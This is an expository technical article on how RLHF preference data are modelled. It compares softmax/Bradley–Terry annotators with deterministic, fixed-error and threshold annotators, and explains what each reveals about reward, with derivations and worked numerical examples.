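# Softmax and deterministic models of how annotators choose, and what preference data reveals about reward

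## Pairwise preferences, reward and models of the annotator

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems, above all large language models, on people's judgments of their output. Usually, an annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. A separate model, the reward model, learns from many such choices to assign any response a number, called its reward. The language model then learns to write responses that get high rewards. Annotators don't report rewards, so developers infer them from the choices. To do this, they need to assume how an annotator who finds one response better than another by some amount will choose between them. This assumption is an annotator response model, a rule that gives the probability of each choice from the rewards of the options.

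Two rules for how annotators choose matter most. Under the softmax rule, which for two options is the Bradley–Terry model, annotators choose the better option more often the larger its advantage. Under the deterministic rule, they always choose the better option. The two rules support very different conclusions from preference data. With enough data, annotators who follow the softmax rule reveal more about reward, even though they make mistakes, because how often they choose the better option depends on the size of its advantage.

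### From comparisons to a trained policy

The standard pipeline has three stages. Developers first fine-tune a language model, already trained to predict text, on demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good answers. They then collect comparisons and train the reward model on them. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

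Researchers collect comparisons mostly for practical reasons. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, and that for qualities such as tone or harmlessness no single correct answer exists. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists less bias, inconsistency and subjectivity among the advantages of comparisons over numerical ratings. Each comparison carries little information, as the survey also notes, because a choice between two options conveys at most one bit.

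Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on the responses of many language models. A user asks who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answers "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions can change. The annotator prefers GPT-4's answer. The record used for training contains only the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected response. It doesn't show whether the annotator thought the rejected answer was useless or only slightly worse, or whether the same annotator would make the same choice on another day.

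The usual reward model is itself a language model with a small extra layer, which converts the model's internal representation of the last token into a single number. Lambert (2025), in a textbook also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the training step. The reward model scores both responses, and the training program computes the loss

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

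Suppose the model gives the chosen response a reward of 2 and the rejected one a reward of 1. Then σ(1) is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the two rewards are swapped, σ(−1) is 0.27 and the loss rises to 1.31. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the average loss over all the comparisons, usually in a single pass through the data, since further passes tend to overfit.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards. The quantity σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) is the probability that a softmax annotator would make the observed choice, so minimizing the loss finds the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable under the softmax rule. A developer who uses the standard loss and interprets the output as the annotator's reward is therefore assuming that the annotator chooses by the softmax rule.

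In the last stage the language model becomes the policy, that is, the rule that assigns a probability to each possible response y to a prompt x. Reinforcement learning looks for the policy π that maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The first term is the average reward of the policy's responses. The second is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model π_ref, typically the model from the first stage. The KL weight λ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, Liu and colleagues warn, the policy may exploit weaknesses of an imperfect reward model instead of getting better. According to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), training code estimates the penalty token by token from sampled text. Because the objective averages rewards and weighs them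 against a penalty, it depends on the sizes of the reward differences as well as their signs, even though the annotators only chose between responses.

RLHF became widely known through ChatGPT, and Lambert now describes it as one part of a longer post-training process that also includes instruction fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Language models now supply many of the comparisons. Lambert reports that synthetic preferences perform about as well as human ones in academic work, though the leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage. Both kinds of data require a model of how the annotator chooses.

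### Why choices alone leave reward open

More than one assignment of reward can explain why an annotator picks A over B every time. The natural explanation is that A has more reward, but the same choices would come from an annotator who gives B more reward and deliberately picks the worse option, or from one who gives both the same reward and always clicks on A out of habit.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turned this observation into a theorem. They describe an agent by two hidden parts, a reward function and a "planner" that converts the reward function into behavior and contains all of the agent's rationality and bias. They first prove that for any behavior and any reward function, some planner produces that behavior from that reward function, because a planner can produce the same behavior whatever the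 reward. They assume that the observer already knows the agent's behavior completely, so more data on it would not help.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations is not enough to identify a person's reward from their behavior. Reversing the sign of the reward and making the planner seek low reward instead of high leaves the behavior the same, and the explanation is hardly more complicated. Some of the absurd explanations are among the simplest. On their account, the observer needs a "normative assumption" about the reward or the planner that no amount of observation can supply.

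Their formal setting is an agent acting in an environment, but the argument applies directly to annotators if a table of choice probabilities replaces the behavior and a response model replaces the planner. A developer is right to dismiss the possibility that an annotator deliberately picks the worse answer, but only because of what the developer knows about people. The preference data can't rule it out, since the chosen and rejected responses would be the same either way.

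### Two rules and one example

For options i and j with rewards r_i and r_j, the two rules are:

Softmax: P(i over j) = exp(βr_i) / (exp(βr_i) + exp(βr_j)) = σ(β(r_i − r_j)).

Deterministic: P(i over j) = 1 if r_i > r_j, and 0 if r_i < r_j.

The choice precision β sets how sharply a softmax annotator's choices follow reward differences. The softmax rule has a long history in psychology and economics. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) extended it from comparisons to many other kinds of human feedback, treating each as an approximately reward-maximizing choice from a set of options. The deterministic rule needs a convention for ties and has variants that allow a fixed rate of error.

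Take three responses to one prompt, with rewards A = 3, B = 1 and C = 0, and let β = 1.

| Pair | Reward difference | Softmax probability | Log-odds | Deterministic probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 2 | 0.88 | 2 | 1 |
| B over C | 1 | 0.73 | 1 | 1 |
| A over C | 3 | 0.95 | 3 | 1 |

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the two choices' probabilities. For A and B that is log(0.88/0.12), or about 2. In a thousand comparisons of B with C, the softmax annotator picks C about 269 times, while the deterministic annotator never picks it.

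Both columns of probabilities show that A has more reward than B, and B more than C. This information is ordinal, meaning that it ranks the options by reward. The softmax column also gives cardinal information, which is about how large the reward differences are relative to each other. Under the softmax rule, the log-odds equal β times the reward difference. The log-odds for A over B are twice those for B over C, so the reward difference between A and B must be twice the difference between B and C.

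If B's reward rises from 1 to 2 while A's and C's stay the same, the softmax annotator picks A over B with probability 0.73 instead of 0.88, and B over C with probability 0.88 instead of 0.73. Enough comparisons would reveal this change. The deterministic annotator still makes all three choices with probability 1, so its choices are consistent with any reward for B between C's and A's.

Neither rule lets us recover the numbers 3, 1 and 0 themselves. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes what can be recovered in terms of the changes to a reward function that leave the data it produces the same. If two reward functions produce the same data exactly when one of these changes turns the first into the second, then the data determine reward "up to" those changes. Reward is also said to be "identified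 up to" them, meaning that it can be recovered from unlimited data except for those changes. Unlimited data here means that the annotator has judged every pair so often that the choice probabilities are known exactly.

For the softmax annotator with a known β, adding a constant is the only change to the rewards that leaves the choice probabilities the same. Rewards of 103, 101 and 100 give the same three probabilities as 3, 1 and 0, because only differences enter the formula. The constant can differ between prompts, since annotators compare responses to the same prompt. If β is unknown, the rewards can also be rescaled. For example, rewards of 6, 2 and 0 with β = 0.5 give the same probabilities again. The data then identify reward up to an added constant and a positive scale factor, so they determine the two-to-one ratio of the reward differences but not the zero point or the unit.

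A deterministic annotator's choices identify reward only up to order-preserving changes. Rewards of 1000, 1 and 0 fit the choices as well as 3, 1 and 0 do, and so do 3, 2.99 and 0. The choices therefore don't determine the zero, the unit or the ratios of the differences between rewards.

Skalse and colleagues note that it is odd for noisy comparisons to leave less ambiguity about reward than noiseless ones. The softmax annotator's mistakes are informative because their frequency depends on how much the options differ in reward. Skalse and colleagues add that the result depends very heavily on the exact structure of the noise and on the assumption of infinite data.

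Inferring reward differences from choice probabilities depends heavily on the assumed structure of the noise, even with three options. The response curve is the function that turns a reward difference into a choice probability, and the S-shaped σ is only one candidate. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) writes the curve as a general function F and obtains the Bradley–Terry model when F is σ. Suppose annotators choose the top option over the middle one with probability 0.88, the middle over the bottom with probability 0.73, and the top over the bottom with probability 0.95. Under σ, the reward steps are 2 and 1. If a developer assumes only that the curve rises and treats the two options symmetrically, steps of 1.1 and 1 fit equally well, because some such curve passes through 0.73 at a difference of 1, 0.88 at 1.1 and 0.95 at 2.1. The developer can still conclude that the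 upper step is larger, but the conclusion that it is twice as large also depends on assuming σ.

### The two limits of choice precision

The deterministic annotator is what a softmax annotator becomes as β grows without limit. This is easiest to see from the form σ(β(r_i − r_j)) = 1/(1 + exp(−β(r_i − r_j))). If i has the higher reward, the exponential shrinks toward zero as β grows and the probability approaches 1. If i has the lower reward, the exponential grows without bound and the probability approaches 0. At β = 0 the exponential equals 1 whatever the rewards are, and every comparison is a coin flip. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) describes these two ends as a random human and one who puts all probability on the optimal choices. With the rewards of the example:

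| β | A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| 5 | above 0.999 | 0.993 | above 0.999 |
| without limit | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Exact ties are the only exception, because two options with equal rewards each have a probability of one half at every β, and therefore also in the limit.

The formula contains only the product of β and the rewards, so choices alone cannot distinguish a precise annotator who sees small differences in reward from a careless one who sees large differences. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that estimating β requires a calibration task on which the true rewards are already known. Most developers avoid this by fixing β, commonly at 1, which amounts to measuring reward in log-odds. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) lets β vary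 between comparisons, depending on how reliable each judgment is expected to be.

With unlimited data, choices reveal the most about reward when the annotator's precision, β, is positive and finite. They then reveal both the order of A, B and C and the relative sizes of the steps between them, because the log-odds are 2β for A over B and β for B over C, and their ratio is 2 for any such β. At β = 0 the choices are unrelated to reward, so they don't reveal even the order. In the limit of infinite β, where choices are deterministic, they reveal only the order.

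The relative sizes of the steps become impractical to measure long before the limit, though. At β = 10, the softmax annotator picks C over B about once in 22,000 comparisons, and B over A about once in 485 million. A developer with a million comparisons of each pair would expect to see around 45 mistakes on the first pair and none on the second. From those counts, the developer could infer that the step from B to A is larger than the step from C to B, but not whether it is twice or ten times as large.

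## The softmax annotator and the Bradley–Terry formula

The softmax rule is much older than language models. Psychologists developed it to measure impressions, a mathematician to rate chess players, and statisticians to rank items that judges had compared in pairs. They adopted it for different reasons, and each reason amounts to a different assumption about annotators.

### Where the formula came from

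In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Louis Thurstone wanted to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting specimens or children's drawings. An observer who compares the same two specimens on different occasions doesn't always prefer the same one. Thurstone explained this by supposing that each specimen produces an impression that fluctuates randomly around a typical value, and that the observer always picks the specimen with the stronger impression at that moment. He conceded that this rule is probably not quite right when the two impressions are almost equal.

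Thurstone could then turn proportions into distances. In Case V, the simplest version of his law, the impressions of all specimens follow normal curves with the same spread. If an observer prefers one specimen to another 84 percent of the time, the typical impressions of the two lie about 1.4 standard deviations apart. In *Three Psychophysical Laws* Thurstone stressed that these are not proportions of correct judgments, because such qualities have no objective standard of correctness. The same is true when an annotator compares two poems. A softmax annotator makes a "mistake" only in the sense of picking the option to which that annotator assigns less reward.

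Ernst Zermelo modelled chess by giving each player a positive strength π and setting the probability that player i beats player j to π_i / (π_i + π_j). His paper appeared in 1929, though *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) dates it to 1928. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently rediscovered the formula in 1952, and it is named after them. They were working on the statistics of experiments in which each judge sees only some of the items, and the smallest such design has judges compare two items at a time.

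In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived the formula from an axiom about choice probabilities, without any account of impressions, as part of a general theory of choice among any number of options. According to Decision Science News, a blog on decision research, Luce offered the axiom as a simple theory with many surprising consequences, not as the correct theory of choice. He wanted researchers to be able to see which part of the theory to change when people violated one of those consequences.

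Setting Zermelo's strengths to π_i = exp(βr_i) turns his formula into the softmax rule, so the strengths and the softmax annotator's rewards are two ways of writing the same model.

### Deriving the formula from Luce's axiom

Luce's axiom links the choices a person makes from a large set of options to the choices the same person makes from a smaller one. Let T be the full set and S a subset of it. The axiom requires that

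P_S(i) = P_T(i) / (the sum of P_T(k) over all options k in S).

When options are removed, the probabilities of the remaining ones are all scaled up by the same factor so that they again sum to 1. Dividing the equation for option i by the equation for option j cancels the sum and gives P_S(i)/P_S(j) = P_T(i)/P_T(j). The odds between two options therefore don't depend on which other options are available.

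The softmax rule follows in two steps. We first give each option i the weight v_i = P_T(i), the probability that the annotator chooses it from the full set. For a pair i and j, the axiom then gives P(i over j) = v_i / (v_i + v_j). Next, we define reward as r_i = log(v_i)/β. This means v_i = exp(βr_i), and substituting it into the formula gives the softmax rule.

With rewards A = 3, B = 1 and C = 0 and β = 1, a softmax annotator who picks the best of all three responses picks A with probability 0.844, B with 0.114 and C with 0.042. If we remove C, A's probability becomes 0.844/(0.844 + 0.114), or 0.88, which is the value the Bradley–Terry formula gives for A against B. The odds of A against B are about 7.4 to 1 with or without C.

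The derivation requires every option to have some chance of being chosen. A deterministic annotator picks A from the full set every time, so B and C have weight zero, and the axiom gives no prediction for B against C. The derivation also defines reward as the logarithm of the weight, up to the factor β. The axiom guarantees that some numbers reproduce the choices, but not that they measure how good the options are to the annotator.

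Most preference data consist of pairs, and on pairs alone nobody can test Luce's axiom. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024), in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule for an Arbitrary Collection of Menus*, point out that it is vacuous there, since the only smaller sets contain a single option. For pairs, the statistician I. J. Good had proposed a different condition in 1955, namely that odds multiply along a chain:

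odds(i over k) = odds(i over j) × odds(j over k).

This condition is enough to derive the Bradley–Terry model. We pick any option C as a reference point and define the reward r_i of every other option i as its log-odds against C. Taking logarithms of Good's condition gives log-odds(i over C) = log-odds(i over j) + log-odds(j over C). Rearranging gives log-odds(i over j) = r_i − r_j, which is the softmax rule with β = 1.

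Hamilton and colleagues describe Thomas Jech's argument for the condition. Suppose A and C never meet, and we can compare them only through B. We count a win for A if A beats B and B beats C, a win for C if C beats B and B beats A, and otherwise suspend judgment. The odds of A against C then equal the odds of A against B times the odds of B against C. Jech claimed that this was the only correct way to compare teams in an incomplete tournament, which Hamilton and colleagues find "a little bold". His argument is about how to keep score fairly, and gives no reason to expect that annotators who compare A with C directly will choose in those proportions.

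### Deriving the formula from hidden noise

The other derivation keeps Thurstone's model but changes the distribution of the random disturbances. An annotator comparing options i and j perceives their values as r_i + ε_i and r_j + ε_j, where ε_i and ε_j are independent random disturbances. The annotator always picks the option with the larger perceived value. Suppose B has reward 1 and C has reward 0. If the disturbances are −0.4 for B and 0.9 for C, the perceived values are 0.6 and 0.9, and the annotator picks C.

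The softmax rule results if the disturbances follow a Gumbel distribution, for which

P(ε ≤ x) = exp(−exp(−βx)).

The disturbances follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right. Statisticians mainly use it to model the largest of many random values. Its standard deviation is about 1.28/β, so a precise annotator, with a high β, has small disturbances.

The proof is short if we turn the contest for the largest value into a race. A Gumbel disturbance can be written as ε = −log(Y)/β, where Y is a waiting time with P(Y > t) = exp(−t). The annotator picks i when

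r_i − log(Y_i)/β > r_j − log(Y_j)/β.

Multiplying by −β and taking exponentials reverses the inequality and gives Y_i/exp(βr_i) < Y_j/exp(βr_j). Each side is again a random waiting time. Write w_i for exp(βr_i). The waiting time of i exceeds t with probability exp(−w_i t), and its density at t is w_i exp(−w_i t). Option i wins if it finishes at some time t while j is still running, so

P(i over j) = ∫ w_i exp(−w_i t) · exp(−w_j t) dt = w_i / (w_i + w_j),

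with the integral running from zero to infinity. Substituting exp(βr_i) back in gives the softmax rule, σ(β(r_i − r_j)).

The same calculation gives the distribution of the difference between the two disturbances. The annotator picks i exactly when ε_j − ε_i is smaller than r_i − r_j. Since this happens with probability σ(β(r_i − r_j)) for any pair of rewards, ε_j − ε_i falls below any value d with probability σ(βd), which is the cumulative distribution function of a logistic distribution. The race argument also covers more than two options, and the annotator then picks option i with probability w_i divided by the sum of all the weights, as Luce's axiom requires.

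Eric Holman and Anthony Marley discovered this link between Thurstone and Luce. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, asked whether disturbances with other distributions would also produce it. For choices between pairs, some would, because other distributions also have logistic differences, though the known example takes a page to write down and Yellott doubted anyone would base a theory on it. Once people also choose among three options, only the Gumbel distribution produces choices that satisfy Luce's axiom.

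On this account, the softmax annotator is a deterministic chooser whose choices depend on disturbances that the developer can't see. From choice frequencies alone, the developer can't distinguish this annotator from one who chooses at random with the same odds. How long a disturbance lasts does affect the data, however. If an annotator judges B against C twice and the disturbances are fresh each time, the two answers differ with probability 2 × 0.73 × 0.27, or about 39 percent. If each annotator's disturbances are permanent, the two answers never differ, and all the variation is between people.

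### The assumption behind preference labels

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, use permanent disturbances of this kind to state what a developer assumes when applying the Bradley–Terry model to annotation. They suppose that each response y to a prompt x has a fixed true reward r(x, y), and that annotator a perceives this reward plus a personal bias b(x, y, a) and deterministically picks the response with the higher sum. They also assume that the difference between the two responses' biases follows a standard logistic distribution across annotators. The probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers the first response is then σ(r(x, y_1) − r(x, y_2)).

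The last assumption is consistent. If each response has its own independent Gumbel bias, the bias differences between A and B, B and C, and A and C are all logistic. The difference between A and C is the sum of the other two, and the sum of two independent logistic variables isn't logistic. But Sun and colleagues point out that these two differences aren't independent, because both involve the bias for B.

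In their version, a probability of 0.73 for B over C means that 73 percent of annotators would prefer B, and each would give the same answer if asked again. The log-odds then measure the gap in reward relative to the spread of opinion among annotators, and the model does not assume that annotators are careless. Sun and colleagues note that the formula also follows if the perceived scores are fixed and the randomness lies in the comparison, so using it doesn't commit developers to either interpretation.

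Using one logistic distribution for all prompts and responses is a strong assumption, because it requires annotators to differ as much about which of two answers names the right president as about which of two poems is more moving. Thurstone raised a related concern when he extended his law from one observer to a group. He thought it safe to assume a normal distribution of impressions for handwriting only if the group was not "split in some curious way with prejudices" about particular features. If half the annotators love long answers and the other half hate them, their biases form two clusters, which neither a Gumbel nor a normal distribution describes.

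### What the formula forbids

The softmax rule is open to test because it limits which combinations of choice frequencies can occur together. The log-odds must add along a chain. In the running example, log-odds of 2 for A over B and 1 for B over C require 3 for A over C. A developer who knows only the frequencies p for A over B and q for B over C can make the prediction without computing any rewards:

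P(A over C) = pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)).

With p = 0.88 and q = 0.73, this gives 0.95. If annotators instead chose A over C 85 percent of the time, the log-odds would be 1.7, and no set of rewards for the three responses would reproduce all three frequencies.

The rule also excludes cycles in which annotators choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each more than half the time, because A's reward would then have to exceed itself. Any response curve that rises with the reward difference and equals one half at zero excludes such cycles, so finding one would be evidence against all these models, including softmax.

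Single judgments can still form a cycle by chance. A softmax annotator who judges each of the three pairs once will choose A over B, B over C and C over A with probability 0.88 × 0.73 × 0.047, or about 3 percent. The opposite cycle has the same probability, 0.12 × 0.27 × 0.95. The two probabilities are equal for any rewards, which is another way of stating Good's condition. A single cycle is therefore no evidence against the model, but a tendency for cycles to run in one direction would be.

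Ordinary preference datasets can rarely reveal such violations. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm show that the model has testable consequences only where comparisons form a loop, such as A with B, B with C, and C with A. A dataset with two responses per prompt contains no loops. The model can reproduce any true frequency strictly between 0 and 1 for each pair by giving one response a reward of zero and the other a suitable reward. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm also prove that the model fixes relative rewards only among options connected by a chain of comparisons. A reward model assigns comparable-looking numbers to responses to different prompts, but those numbers come from how the network generalizes. To test the softmax rule itself, researchers need repeated judgments of at least three responses to the same prompt.

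### Red buses and blue buses

The best-known objection to Luce's axiom is about near-duplicates. Suppose a commuter chooses between a car and a red bus and takes each half the time. The bus company then adds a blue bus, identical except for its color. The axiom implies that the odds between the car and the red bus stay at 1 to 1. The commuter has no reason to prefer one color, so the odds between the buses are also 1 to 1. Each option therefore gets one third, and the car's share falls from a half to a third. A sensible forecast would leave the car at one half and give each bus a quarter.

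The formula goes wrong because the noise derivation gives the red and blue buses independent disturbances, so the buses have two chances to beat the car. If the buses have equal rewards, the pair is chosen as often as a single bus whose reward is higher by log(2)/β. For a real commuter, whatever makes the bus attractive on a given morning, such as rain or a lack of parking, applies equally to both buses. Their disturbances should therefore be almost the same, and adding a second bus should barely change how often the commuter takes a bus.

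Duplicates are not a problem for Luce's axiom if every option has the same number of copies. Yellott imagines someone who can have one drink from a table with a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk, or from a table with k identical copies of each. The chance of choosing coffee should be the same at both tables, and the axiom implies that it is, because k cancels from the fraction. Yellott proved that among models with independent disturbances, only the Gumbel model has this property for every k. The axiom fails when one option has copies and its rivals don't, as can easily happen when annotators pick the best of several sampled responses and two are paraphrases. According to Decision Science News, the similarity of items is one of the things Luce deliberately left out of the axiom, and later theorists put it back in.

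In the bus example the pairwise frequencies are all one half, so they fit the Bradley–Terry model. But pairwise data can violate the model when two similar responses differ slightly in quality. Suppose annotators split evenly between response R and a differently organized response S. Correcting a typo in R gives R′, which annotators choose over S 52 percent of the time. The additive rule then predicts that they will choose R′ over R 52 percent of the time. Nearly everyone would actually pick R′, because their opinions about how R is organized apply equally to R′ and cancel out. Thurstone's general law has a term for this correlation between an annotator's impressions of two responses, but his simplest case sets it to zero, as the softmax rule does.

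### The logistic curve and the normal curve

Thurstone's Case V differs from the softmax rule only in the shape of the response curve. It assumes normal disturbances, whose difference is also normal, so the normal cumulative curve replaces σ. Thurstone wrote that researchers might try triangular and other distributions, and that he had settled on the normal one because its scale values agreed very closely with experiments.

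The table compares the two curves after scaling the normal one to agree with the logistic at a reward difference of 1.

| Reward difference | Logistic curve | Normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.891 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.968 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.999 |

The normal and logistic curves are hard to tell apart over the range where annotators often disagree. Luce published a table showing that the two models make almost identical predictions for pairs, and Hamilton and colleagues report that the fitted models are usually very similar in practice. Chains of comparisons separate the curves only slightly. If annotators choose A over B with probability 0.88 and B over C with probability 0.73, the normal curve predicts that they choose A over C with probability 0.964, while the logistic curve predicts 0.953. A researcher would need roughly two thousand judgments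 of each of the three pairs for this gap to reach two standard errors.

The curves diverge for lopsided pairs. At a reward difference of 5, the logistic annotator picks the worse option about once in 150 comparisons and the normal annotator about once in 970. The curves also disagree when a developer infers rewards from choice frequencies. If annotators choose one response over another 99.9 percent of the time, the logistic curve implies a reward difference of 6.9 and the normal curve one of 5.0, in units where a 73 percent preference corresponds to a difference of 1. Evidence that either curve fits well for closely matched pairs therefore gives little support to its estimates of large differences. Sun and colleagues attribute the preference for the logistic curve in game ratings to a better empirical fit and to mathematical convenience. Convenience is also an advantage for reward models,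 because their simple training loss comes from the logistic curve.

### Which comparison data the model can represent

The argument so far has started from an annotator and worked towards the data. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (February 2026) start instead from the training records and ask when any rewards exist that reproduce the choice probabilities in them.

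Let P(x, y, y′) be the probability that a record has prompt x, chosen response y and rejected response y′. When y and y′ meet, y wins with probability P(x, y, y′) / (P(x, y, y′) + P(x, y′, y)). Pukdee and colleagues prove that a Bradley–Terry model can represent these probabilities if and only if some positive function h satisfies

P(x, y, y′) / P(x, y′, y) = h(x, y) / h(x, y′)

for every pair that occurs in the data. The left side is the odds of y over y′, so the condition is that the odds split into one factor for each response. The reward is the logarithm of h. Deterministic choices fail the condition, because one of the two probabilities is zero and h must be positive.

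They also give a condition on how the data arise. Suppose that, for each prompt, one source supplies the chosen response with probabilities p₊ and an independent source supplies the rejected response with probabilities p₋. Then a Bradley–Terry model always represents the data, and the reward is

r(x, y) = log(p₊(y | x) / p₋(y | x)).

For example, let the rejected response be A, B or C with probability one third each, and let the chosen response be A, B or C with probabilities 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. If we leave out records in which both responses are the same, A beats B with odds of 0.844 to 0.114, or 7.4 to 1, the same as for the softmax annotator with rewards 3, 1 and 0. Conversely, if a Bradley–Terry model represents a dataset, some independent pair of sources would give the same choice probabilities, but the dataset need not have come from such a pair.

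Pukdee and colleagues note that developers can meet the independence condition by taking chosen responses from a "good" generator and rejected ones from a "bad" generator. Such data fit the Bradley–Terry model even though nobody has compared any responses. The fitted reward measures how much more often the good generator produces a response than the bad one does. If the good generator produces a response ten times as often, its reward is log 10, or about 2.3, whether or not anyone likes it. A perfect fit to the formula is therefore not evidence that a softmax annotator produced the data.

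Training returns rewards even when no rewards can reproduce the choice probabilities. Pukdee and colleagues show that minimizing the standard loss finds the Bradley–Terry model whose probabilities are closest to the real ones in average KL divergence, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. The result can depend heavily on those weights. Suppose annotators choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each 70 percent of the time. If the developer collects all three comparisons equally often, the best fit gives every response the same reward and predicts a 50–50 split for each pair. If the developer never compares C with A, the best fit gives A, B and C rewards of about 1.7, 0.85 and 0, which match the collected data perfectly. The model then predicts that annotators will choose A over C 84 percent of the time, but they do so 30 percent of the time.

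## The deterministic annotator and its variants

A deterministic annotator always chooses the option with the higher reward. Researchers mostly use this rule to simulate annotators, since a program with access to the true reward can label thousands of comparisons without a person. They also have to decide what the annotator does when two options have the same reward.

### Ties

Versions of the deterministic annotator differ in how they handle ties. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences on simulated robots, has the annotator choose the first option if its reward is higher and the second otherwise, so ties always go to the second. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives each tied option a probability of one half, as the softmax rule does. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human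 Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) lets its simulated annotator answer that it is indifferent.

Ties are easier to detect under some of these conventions than others. An answer of "indifferent" reveals a tie directly. If the annotator flips a coin, the developer has to repeat the question, and the probability that ten answers all agree is only 1 in 512. The annotator in *B-Pref* picks whichever option comes second, so repeating the question always produces the same answer, but swapping the options changes the choice and reveals the tie.

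Ties are worth detecting because a tie fixes the reward difference at exactly zero, while a strict choice gives only its sign. Christiano and colleagues often saw ties in Atari games because neither of the two short clips being compared contained any reward. They found that these ties still gave the reward model significant information, as long as they were not too common.

### Annotators who err at a fixed rate

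People sometimes click the wrong button, even when one option is far better. A fixed-error annotator identifies the better option and then reports the other one with probability ε:

P(i over j) = 1 − ε if r_i > r_j, and ε if r_i < r_j.

Lee and colleagues include such an annotator with ε = 0.1. It errs one time in ten, whether the reward difference is small or large.

Christiano and colleagues had already built a constant error rate into the response model they used for human annotators. They assumed that the annotator answers at random 10 percent of the time and follows the softmax rule otherwise, so that

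P(i over j) = 0.9 · σ(r_i − r_j) + 0.05.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" adds to the softmax model a 10 percent chance that the annotator answers at random. Half of the random answers are correct by luck, so the error rate levels off at 5 percent as the reward difference grows. The paper justifies this change on the grounds that people have a constant probability of making an error, even when the reward difference is extreme. The change also limits how much one wrong click can add to the loss. Under the pure softmax rule, a wrong click on a pair whose rewards differ by 10 adds a loss of about 10. With random answers in the model, the loss from one click can't exceed log 20, or about 3.

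If the error rate is the same for every pair, choice frequencies don't depend on the size of the reward differences. With rewards A = 3, B = 1 and C = 0 and ε = 0.1, the fixed-error annotator picks the better option 90 percent of the time in all three pairs. A developer who assumed the softmax rule would infer a reward difference of log 9, or about 2.2, from any one pair. Under that rule, differences of 2.2 between A and B and between B and C would add up to 4.4 between A and C, and the annotator would pick A over C 98.8 percent of the time instead of 90. Comparing all three pairs would therefore expose the wrong assumption.

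*Residual Reward Models* (2025), a paper on robot learning, contrasts the softmax annotator, who is noisy on close comparisons, with the fixed-error annotator, who mislabels easy and hard comparisons equally often. It says the fixed-error annotator "injects labels that no reward function can explain". This claim is right if the developer fits the deterministic rule, because wrong labels can form cycles. If the developer fits the softmax rule, wrong labels on easy pairs are improbable but possible.

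### Annotators who cannot tell close options apart

A threshold annotator notices a reward difference only if it reaches some size δ:

P(i over j) = 1 if r_i − r_j ≥ δ, 0 if r_j − r_i ≥ δ, and 1/2 otherwise.

The simulated annotators in *B-Pref* and in *RIME* (2024), a method for learning from noisy preferences, label such close pairs as equal. The formula instead describes an annotator who has to choose and does so by flipping a coin.

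The threshold annotator's choices give some information about the sizes of reward gaps, which the deterministic annotator's choices do not. If δ = 1.5 and A, B and C have rewards of 3, 1 and 0, the threshold annotator always picks A over B but splits evenly between B and C. A developer can conclude from these choices, without knowing δ, that the gap between A and B is larger than the gap between B and C.

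However, developers shouldn't assume that responses too close to tell apart have equal rewards. If three responses have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the same annotator can't separate the top response from the middle one or the middle one from the bottom one, but always picks the top over the bottom. Treating the close pairs as exact ties would imply that all three have the same reward.

The table gives the probability of choosing the better option under each rule, with β = 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 1.5. The last column shows the mixture that Christiano and colleagues used. At a difference of zero, every rule in the table gives each option a probability of one half.

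| Reward difference | Deterministic | Softmax | Fixed error | Threshold | Softmax with 10% random answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.993 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.944 |
| 10 | 1 | above 0.999 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.950 |

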